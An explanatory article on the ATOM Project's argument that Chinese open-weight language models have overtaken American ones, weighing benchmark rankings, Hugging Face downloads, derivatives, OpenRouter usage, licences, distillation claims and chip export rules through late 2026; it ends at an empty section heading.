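# The ATOM Project's case that Chinese open-weight AI models have overtaken American ones

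## What the ATOM Project is and what it argues

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is a campaign that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched in August 2025 to persuade American companies, funders and government to build more open AI models. Its central claim is that Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have overtaken American ones in models that anyone can download, in both quality and number of users. Lambert expects the United States to lose its leadership in AI research and a good deal of influence as a result. The claim covers only these open models. Lambert granted in 2025 that the best models overall were American, but their makers do not offer them for download.

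### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the training process adjusts to improve the predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters. A model with a few billion can run on a laptop or even a phone. The strongest models have hundreds of billions or more and need servers full of GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

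A trained model's parameters, or weights, are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes them. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Meta's Llama, the GLM models of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek's models. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or most of OpenAI's GPT models, the maker keeps the files, and customers send text to the maker's service and get answers back. The difference mattered in July 2026, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explained that Moonshot's plan to publish the weights would let other organisations host and modify K3 on their own machines.

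An outsider can learn little from published weights about how the developer made the model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so that other researchers can study or repeat the process. The best-known American example is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 releases Olmo's full training data, its training process and its checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The programmer Simon Willison singled this out as unusual among open-weight models, and it still is. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some models fall in between. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gave the example of Nvidia's Nemotron,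 which comes with much but not all of its training data.

Open weights also let people change a model. A developer can fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on examples of a particular task, which costs far less than training a new one. The result is called a derivative, and the original is its base model. Most open models and their derivatives are hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. Hugging Face's public records of downloads and derivatives provide most of the evidence about who uses which models.

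### From the "American DeepSeek" to the ATOM memo

After a doctorate at Berkeley, Lambert worked at Hugging Face, then joined Ai2 in October 2023. There he led post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, for the open model Olmo. In July 2025 he published *The American DeepSeek Project* in his newsletter, Interconnects. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose models V3 and R1 had shown the previous winter that an open-weight model could compete with the best closed ones. Lambert proposed that Americans build a fully open model of the same scale within two years. He estimated that it would cost roughly $100 million to $500 million, most of it for computing.

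Lambert's target was modest in that he wanted fully open models in 2027 to be as capable as the leading models of 2025, and did not expect them to match the best models of 2027. Competition with China was half of his case. The other half was his worry that the only models worth building on would be closed ones from a few companies, most of which are American.

The ATOM Project's founding essay, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, appeared on Interconnects a month later, on 4 August 2025. Lambert introduced it as a more mature form of the same idea. The essay puts rivalry with China first and sets a more ambitious goal, which is for America to have open models that are the best in the world, with the first arriving within 6 to 12 months. Lambert described the project as "a community movement, rather than me fundraising" or starting an organisation, and he asked readers to sign in support.

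The notable signatories on the ATOM Project's website include the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning; Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, software used in much AI research; and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Others run organisations with a direct interest in open models. Clement Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, and Ali Farhadi signed as chief executive of Ai2.

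Lambert has such an interest too. In the July post he wrote that he wanted to do the work at Ai2, so his own employer was an obvious candidate for the money he was urging others to spend. He has since left Ai2. In *Farewell Ai2* he said he would go on working for open models, and he is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit devoted to open research on frontier AI. On his newsletter's about page, he discloses that he has also been a paid adviser since June 2026 to Arcee AI, an American company that builds open-weight models, and says that he invests only in index funds.

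Lambert has been open about this, and it doesn't make his numbers wrong. It matters more for his proposed remedy than for his account of the trend, since anyone can look up a model's downloads, while the case for funding more American labs rests largely on judgement. But he also co-wrote the most thorough measurement of the trend he is campaigning about. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and their makers. The policy recommendations are in the memo rather than the report, but a count by someone outside the campaign would still be more useful here than if the main investigator had not taken a side.

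### The argument

The reasoning in the memo runs in four steps.

1. **American labs closed up while Chinese labs opened.** Google invented the Transformer, the design behind all of today's leading language models, and shared it with the world, and other companies built on it. Lambert holds that American companies have increasingly given up this habit of sharing and that Chinese companies have taken it over. They publish their models, and on terms that restrict users less.
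2. **Chinese open models became better.** In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3 was ahead of every open Chinese model. By August 2025, on the two public rankings that Lambert consulted, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies had passed the best American ones.
3. **Users and researchers moved to them.** Downloads of Chinese models were growing faster than downloads of American ones, and developers were choosing Chinese base models for a rising share of new derivatives.
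4. **Research leadership and influence follow.** Researchers work out new ideas on the models they have to hand. If those models are Chinese, Lambert expects the next big advances, and the habits and tools that grow up around them, to centre on China as well.

Quality and use can be measured, but the claim about influence is mostly a forecast. An early step in the argument also has a gap, because publishing a model doesn't by itself make it better. Lambert partly fills this gap by pointing out that the Chinese labs had large amounts of computing power and that some worked closely with universities. On that account, people could adopt the Chinese models because they were open, and wanted to because of the money and talent behind them.

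The point about licences is now dated, because a model's nationality has become a poor guide to its terms. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell a model with hardly any conditions. The contrast between Chinese and American licences was fair in 2025, when DeepSeek used permissive licences and Meta attached its own restrictive terms to Llama. By October 2026, as Lambert told his Harvard audience, Google had moved its Gemma models to Apache 2.0, while Moonshot required a separate agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3 once their revenue passes $20 million. Qwen and DeepSeek remained permissive.

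Lambert argues in the memo that the United States lost its lead in open models because it depended on one company, Meta. No other American company regularly released its best models openly, while China had at least five labs whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. When Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in the spring of 2025, no other American lab could make up for it.

This was a simplification even at the time, since the memo lists Google's Gemma beside Llama among the leading American open models. In November 2025 the ATOM Project added a list of American model builders to its website and noted that the United States and China each had around twenty labs releasing high-quality open models. But many of the American labs were releasing small models, often under restrictive licences. One exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a large model released under Apache 2.0 in the same month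 as the memo. So America lacked companies willing to give away a big, expensive model, which is a narrower shortage than the image of the race suggests. Meta had gone quiet, and the project moved it to a list of companies whose intentions were unclear.

A year later the image no longer fits. Meta has returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, and Reflection, Thinking Machines, Nvidia and Amazon all announced models between October and the start of December 2026. On *Podcast #21*, which Lambert recorded for Interconnects with his co-author Florian Brand, Brand said that "everyone in the US seems to be releasing their own models". Lambert's explanation for Nvidia and Amazon is that they make chips and gain if good models are cheap and plentiful. If the US lost its lead because too few American companies were releasing open models, these releases should be narrowing the gap.

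### The remedy

The memo opens by recommending that America maintain "at least one lab" that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading GPUs. By late 2025, the version on the ATOM Project's website read "multiple labs". The change is smaller than it looks, because the body of the memo had always called for several centres, so that one failed training run would not end the effort and the groups could learn from one another.

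Lambert calls 10,000 GPUs an entry point, enough for a lab to train a large model while trying out ideas for the next one. He warns against spreading the same hardware over many small projects, since none of them could then train a leading model. For the same reason, he thinks public programmes that share computing time among researchers are useful but not enough. He also rejects the often-quoted figure of $5 million for training DeepSeek V3 as a guide to what a lab needs. He estimates that one lab's 10,000 GPUs alone would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot, which quotes a Washington Post report. That matches the bottom of the range he gave in July for the whole two-year project.

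The Chinese models that Lambert says have taken the lead are open-weight, but their makers do not publish the training data. He wants America to go further and build models that are, ideally, fully open. America was not behind by that standard. In November 2025 the ATOM Project called Ai2's Olmo 3, which Lambert had helped to train, the best fully open model anyone had made. One can therefore accept everything he says about China and still think that ordinary open-weight releases from Amazon or Nvidia would be enough. Lambert's separate, scientific argument for full openness is that researchers learn more from a model when they can see how its developers made it.

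### Best, most used, most influential

The memo moves quickly from the best model to the most used model to the country with the most influence, but a country can have one of these without the others. The best open model may be too large for most people to run, so they download a small one that is good enough. People also stay with what they know. By the ATOM Project's count, Llama kept its lead over Qwen in total downloads until September 2025, well after stronger Chinese models had appeared and despite a licence that Lambert considers a burden on users.

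Influence is even harder to judge from a ranking, and Lambert's own work is a good example. In *Farewell Ai2*, he called the institute's models influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with other models of their size. He recalled that when he visited a leading university, many of the graduate students told him they were building on Olmo.

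## Which country has the more capable open models

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones late in 2024 on the two rankings the ATOM Project uses. China still had the best model two years later, but by then Amazon's Ergo had come within about eight points of it on one of the rankings.

### How the project compares countries

Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its maker is headquartered. They then plot the score of each country's best open model at each date, using two separate measures of quality.

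One measure is the Arena rating. Visitors to the Arena website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and Arena uses the votes to calculate ratings similar to those in chess. With a 100-point gap, people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Lambert and Brand use the version that corrects for style, so that a model gains less from long or neatly formatted answers.

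The other measure is the Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version, version 5, on 27 October. It combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, FrontierCode 2.0, models change real software projects, and graders judge whether each project's maintainer would accept the result.

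Comparing only each country's best model is a reasonable way to judge what users can download today, but it doesn't show how many excellent models a country has. It also means a single release can change which country leads. China took the lead on Arena in December 2024 because of one model, DeepSeek V3.

The Arena chart also slightly favours whichever country has more models near the top, which in 2025 was China. Ratings fluctuate a little as new votes come in, and Lambert and Brand never let a country's line fall, so a chance high reading stays on the chart. A country with more top models has more chances at such a reading. The fluctuations are small, though, and they can't explain a lead that also appears on the Index, where Lambert and Brand fit a straight trend line instead.

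### From Llama 3 to Kimi K3

Llama 3 still led in July 2024, but DeepSeek V3 overtook it that December. When the memo appeared on Interconnects on 4 August 2025, Chinese companies had made the top ten open models on Arena and the top three on the Index. The Arena result is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on one company's recent success.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b the next day. It came closer to the Chinese models than any American open model had in some time. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the start of 2026, placed it slightly behind China's MiniMax M2 on the Index. The post took this as a sign that the United States "could very well have the smartest open models again in 2026".

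Chinese companies appeared to have the most capable open models for most of the year. At the end of April, the three leading open models were Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Index among all models, including closed ones.

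American companies were releasing open models too. On 30 July, the American start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling-Small. According to the company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), it performs about as well as Inkling, the company's earlier 975-billion-parameter model, at roughly a quarter of the size. But Inkling-Small scores 13 on the current Index, far below the leading Chinese models.

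### Scores from different versions of the Index

Artificial Analysis replaces tests once the best models have mastered them, and scores can drop sharply when it does. Lambert and Brand give 68.4 as the score of China's best open model in January 2026, but that number comes from an old version of the tests. Under version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis launched the same month, the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-4.7 with 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Comparing 68.4 with today's scores would wrongly suggest that Chinese models had got much worse.

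The same happened in the autumn. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, listed GLM-5.3 at 48.6 in September, but the model now scores 32.

| Model | Score on an older version | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 (October 2026) | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (October 2026) | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.6 (September 2026) | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 (August 2026) | 20 |

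The new tests lowered some scores more than others. Claude Opus 5.5's score stayed the same, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, lost more than half its points. In August Willison had called it "truly astonishing" because it came within a point of a Chinese model almost thirty times its size. On version 5 it is 12 points behind the leading large models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, so the August tests were probably too easy to separate small models from large ones.

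### The position in December 2026

When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, Lambert estimated from memory on his podcast that it scored about 38 on version 5, with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and GLM-5.3 in the low 30s. He was right about GLM-5.3, but Artificial Analysis scores Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, so the Chinese lead is larger than he suggested.

His figure for Ergo fits the detailed results that Amazon (2026) published with the model. Those results cover four of the Index's nine tests, which together carry 45% of its weight. In Terminal-Bench, a model completes tasks using a computer's command line, and in Terminal-Bench-Science it does research tasks the same way. AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase cover office work, and AA-Briefcase gives a rating instead of a percentage.

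| Model | Country | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science | AutomationBench-AA | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 63.3 | 35.7 | 73.3 | 1672 |
| Ergo | US | 46.2 | 21.3 | 70.0 | 1615 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 36.9 | 5.7 | 62.2 | 1498 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 12.9 | 2.9 | 45.6 | 1527 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 5.1 | 1.0 | 49.7 | 1281 |
| Beam | US | 4.5 | 1.0 | 48.5 | 976 |

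Ergo comes second on all four, between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which is where a score of 38 would put it. Amazon ran some of these tests itself and has an interest in the outcome, but its numbers for other companies' models look fair. For example, it reports 12.9% for Inkling 2 Small on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 13%.

Amazon also reports three private tests built from its own work, and Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all of them. Kimi wins eight of the nine public benchmarks. Private tests are harder to train for, which counts in Ergo's favour, but Amazon chose these tests and built Ergo for this kind of work. The public results are therefore a better guide to general strength.

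Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines introduced on 5 November, was the best American open model before Ergo. It scores 31, 18 points higher than Inkling-Small about three months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That is one point below GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reflection's Beam and Meta's Muse Spark Open probably rank lower, since both trail Inkling 2 Small on three of the four tests in the table. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo, too late for Amazon's comparison. The older Nemotron 3 Ultra came last on all four tests, so the new model would have to be far better to compete with Ergo.

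China's lead on the Index depends heavily on Kimi K3.1 Pro. When version 5 came out in late October, Moonshot had not yet published that model's weights, and the best score among downloadable models was 32. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Amazon counts the model as open-weight in its December comparison. If Moonshot had kept it closed, Ergo would have beaten every open model on the October list. Lambert points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro is much bigger than Ergo, which makes it harder for most organisations to run.

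Arena's rankings show slightly more strong Chinese models. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), Ergo ranked fourth among open models on Arena's ranking for agent tasks, meaning coding and other multi-step work. Ergo was the top American entry, so the three models ahead of it were foreign. Inkling 2 Small was four points behind Ergo there and did better in ordinary chat, which is closer to what Lambert and Brand's Arena chart measures.

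Among models that run on a laptop, the two countries are about level. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Qwen3.8 27B, from China's Alibaba, both score 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). They have a similar number of parameters, but Inkling uses about a fifth as many as Qwen for each word or piece of a word. Inkling's longer answers reduce this advantage, but Qwen still needs about 2.8 times as much computing to reach the same score. A year earlier, small models were one of Alibaba's great strengths.

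### How far open models trail closed ones

The best models overall are closed and American. In September 2026, open models were about four months behind them, according to two estimates.

Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 1.74-fold increase would have taken them about 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4). For open models it was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would have caught up in about eleven months if both trends had continued, though Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

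The other estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla reports that the gap on this scale averaged eight points, or about four months. On 1 September it was five points.

When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from three points behind the closed leader on version 4.3 to twelve behind on version 5. The largest differences were on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, where Kimi scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Artificial Analysis had been moving towards private tests to stop developers from gaming its rankings, and 60% of version 5 uses questions or answers that developers can't see. Training aimed at public tests may therefore have raised some open models' earlier scores. But the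 new tests are also harder, and Artificial Analysis has not separated the two effects.

Lambert measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models first passed the score an open model has now reached. Ergo beats GPT-5.5, the leading closed model on the Index at the end of April, on all twelve tests Amazon reports. By a rough version of Lambert's measure, that would put Ergo less than seven months behind on this kind of work.

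An open model that lags closed models by only a few months can still be much less capable. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, the open model Ergo succeeds 21% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5, the closed model that led in April, and 73% for Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from November. When closed models improve this quickly, the lag in months is a poor measure of how much ability a user gives up by choosing an open model.

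### Distillation and access to chips

American officials dispute how much of their progress the Chinese labs made on their own. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The method is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

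In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

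The second view fits the test results better. Distillation could explain how a lab stays a few months behind the leaders, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's own runs, higher than any closed model the company measured, which is hard to achieve by copying alone. The accusation matters more for whether the lead will last. In October, Anthropic published a post on its defences against distillation, and OpenAI followed in November. If such defences work, labs that rely heavily on the outputs of American models should fall further behind, and the next few Chinese releases will be a fair test of how much Chinese labs relied on them.

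The other threat is a shortage of chips. American export controls had kept many advanced Nvidia chips out of China, but Chinese labs could still rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule came too late to affect any of the Chinese models compared here.

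Moonshot may have the most to lose. It makes the only model that clearly beats Ergo on the Index, and it was already short of computing power in July. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented computing power. That is a worst case, since the rule requires licences for the rentals but does not ban them. But Thinking Machines gained 18 points in about three months, and at a similar pace an American lab could pass Kimi K3.1 Pro well before Moonshot had a successor ready.

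## How downloads, fine-tunes and hosted use are counted, and what they show

By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for about four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese language models, although Moonshot makes the strongest Chinese open-weight model. Qwen is the reason China leads the United States in downloads and derivatives. China's lead is even larger on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many different models, and that lead comes from several Chinese companies.

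### What Lambert and Brand count

Lambert and Brand chose about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and left out other kinds of AI model. This greatly affects the result, because many of the most downloaded files on Hugging Face are small tools. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers so that software can search it. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) summary of Hugging Face's summer report. That is more than all the Chinese models on Lambert and Brand's list had received in total by March.

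Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand have saved each model's running total every day since July 2025. For November 2023 to July 2025, Hugging Face gave them figures for six large developers: Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. These older figures fluctuated for no clear reason, so Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from them and left the newer figures unchanged.

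The change in method makes growth look somewhat faster than it was, because spikes count only in the later period. It also came within weeks of China overtaking the United States, so the exact date of the crossover is uncertain. It probably had little effect on who leads, because the newer figures are unfiltered for both countries.

Derivatives are harder to track. A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its base model, and Lambert and Brand rely on these tags. They count a derivative only if it has been downloaded more than five times and its base model is on their list. They exclude copies that were only converted to another file format, usually to run on a personal computer.

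For hosted use, OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand a monthly list of the ten open models that had processed the most tokens, or pieces of words, with each model's token count. A country's token share is the share of those tokens that its models processed.

### Chinese and American totals

By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, days before Lambert published the ATOM memo.

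China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. China's February figure may be slightly inflated because Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models that month. On OpenRouter, China's token share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to a recorded zero in August 2025, which means only that no Llama model was among the ten most used.

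Lambert and Brand's download figures for the three regions add up to 2.04 billion, but elsewhere they give a total of "over 3 billion" for the same period. They don't explain the difference, though their filtering of the older data may account for some of it. Even so, more than two-thirds of the missing billion would have to be American to erase China's lead.

### How much of the lead is Qwen

Qwen had 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, far below the American total. A fair comparison would also exclude Llama, the most popular American family, which had 476 million downloads. The remaining American models had about 247 million, slightly more than the remaining Chinese ones.

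A few small models account for much of Qwen's total. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, had 206.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, almost as many as all Chinese models outside the Qwen family combined had in March.

China's lead in derivatives depends even more heavily on Qwen. In February 2026, developers built 69% of new derivatives on Qwen and about 1% on models from all other Chinese companies combined. Llama had 11%, despite few new releases in the previous year.

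It isn't clear when Qwen became the most popular base model. Lambert and Brand date this to June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam that got through their filter. Llama had its best six months for derivatives in the second half of 2024, so Qwen's lasting lead must have begun later.

On OpenRouter the leading Chinese company has changed repeatedly. DeepSeek had 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025. By January 2026 it was down to 31.1%, and Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released in December. China kept its lead because other Chinese companies took DeepSeek's place. Long Yue (龙玥) reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by the middle of 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, including closed models, were all Chinese, with Claude Opus 4.7 seventh.

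OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so they may follow price and novelty more closely than other users do. Many users of closed models go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic instead. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of AI use in general, but it is good evidence of what developers choose when they can easily compare models.

### Comparing models of similar size

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen leads this group with 44% of its downloads. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47%.

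American models do better in the middle. These were the most downloaded models from each country on 23 May 2026, in millions of downloads:

| Parameters | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (108) | gemma-3-1b-it (36.5) |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (68.6) |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4) |
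| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6) | gpt-oss-20b (68.3) |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6) |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4) | gpt-oss-120b (37.8) |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8) | Llama-3.1-405B (20.6) |

American models lead in four of the seven groups. Two are Llama models from July 2024, which have had a long time to build up downloads. The other two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which beat older Chinese models, in some cases by a wide margin.

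To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size group, b, had at the same age. A score above 1 means model m had more downloads at that age. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model rather than the group's average because one hugely popular model can pull the average far above what is typical.

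Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model of its size had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B's RAM was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at 30 days, 2.7 million, but its RAM was 13.1 because large models usually get far fewer downloads than small ones.

After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 19.4 after two weeks and was still at 11 after 60 days. These scores look high partly because few models of that size were popular, which makes tenth place easy to beat. But gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as the next model in its group, so its success doesn't depend on how Lambert and Brand calculate the metric.

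Kimi and GLM were slow to catch on. At the start of 2026, Interconnects compared adoption of the newer labs' models to "a rounding error". By 23 May, Kimi K2.5 had reached 11.7 million downloads and a compressed version of GLM-5 had reached 7.9 million, though both totals were still small compared with Qwen's. GLM-5 had a RAM score of 20.2 after 30 days, about as high as the best American scores.

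DeepSeek V3.2 shows how misleading an early RAM score can be. It had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, which gave it a score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand list it among the disappointments. Yet by 23 May it had 16 million downloads, more than Kimi K2.5. Either people discovered it late or an automated system began downloading it repeatedly, and the download count doesn't show which.

### What a download leaves out

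Software developers often set up automatic tests that download a model each time they change their code. They tend to use small models because these load quickly, so the tests inflate Qwen's download count in particular. But a company that serves a model to a million customers may download it once and keep its own copy, so download counts miss some of the use of large models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

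Lambert and Brand mention ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face, but their totals don't include its downloads. Counting them would presumably increase China's lead.

Lambert and Brand reply that all the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This is true of countries but less so of companies, whose standing depends heavily on the measure used. Qwen dominates downloads, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter, where Xiaomi won more than a quarter of the tokens with hardly any downloads on Hugging Face. The case that China leads is strong because measures with very different flaws all show it ahead.

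### Why other counts give different shares

Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put China's share of downloads over the previous year at 41%. The American share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found a wider gap in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covered the whole range of models on the site. China had 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States had 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

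| Models counted | China | US | Chinese downloads per American download |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 selected language models (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Popular new models of all kinds (Longpre and colleagues) | 44% | 28% | 1.6 |
| All models (Hugging Face, spring 2026) | 41% | 36.5% | 1.1 |

Lambert and Brand found about 1.6 Chinese downloads for every American one, as did Longpre and colleagues. China's share of all downloads is lower in the Longpre study partly because that study assigns 13.9% of downloads to individual users and another 7.2% to international or online groups.

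The gap is probably narrower in Hugging Face's count because it includes old models. According to Wallstreetcn, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 date from 2022 and none from 2026. Many programs keep using these models for years, whatever happens in language models. The ATOM Project's argument is about language models, so Lambert and Brand's narrower list suits it better. But the claim that China leads in open AI models is weaker when it covers every kind of model.

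Downloads are also hard to attribute when a model has been copied. Independent developers compress popular models to run on cheaper machines, then upload the copies under their own names. Crediting downloads of these copies to the uploader hides which company trained the model. By Hugging Face's count, independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads on its site in 2025.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced each language model back to its original maker. Counted this way, Qwen had 51% of downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. Copies uploaded by others made up 38% of Qwen's downloads, compared with 8% of OpenAI's. An AI system wrote this analysis, so the numbers need some caution, but the figure for Meta can be checked. At the 40.8 million downloads a month it reports, Meta would have about 245 million in six months, close to the 227 million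 that Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, took from Hugging Face's summer report.

Qwen's download total is less certain. Zhang, writing for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put it at more than 3 billion in six months, while Wallstreetcn took a figure of 2.045 billion from the same summer report. The two articles may cover different periods or count copies differently. Both figures are several times Google's 418 million.

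Counts of Qwen derivatives also depend on the definition. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The narrower count passed 150,000 in the summer, when roughly 200 more were appearing each day, and 170,000 in the autumn, roughly in line with that rate.

### American models built on Chinese ones

Hugging Face's summer report found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. This is limited evidence that American developers depend on China, because the count covers very different kinds of work. As Wallstreetcn explained, it includes fine-tuned models as well as models that had only been compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips.

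Much of this work came from chip makers. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in 2026, many of them optimised for their own hardware. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size. Lambert and Brand would exclude simple format conversions from their derivative count, and the summer finding would be weaker if Hugging Face did the same. The finding still shows which models chip makers expect their customers to run.

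American companies had few large models to offer as alternatives, mainly Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported in August that the largest open model had come from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026 so far.

Licences may also have encouraged developers to build on Chinese models. Chinese models still tend to have more permissive licences than American ones, though Google's Gemma and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are now exceptions to that pattern. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026 up to the summer, 81% used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. Among American models of that size, 29% did, and another 30% stated no licence.

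### Downloads of the newest American models

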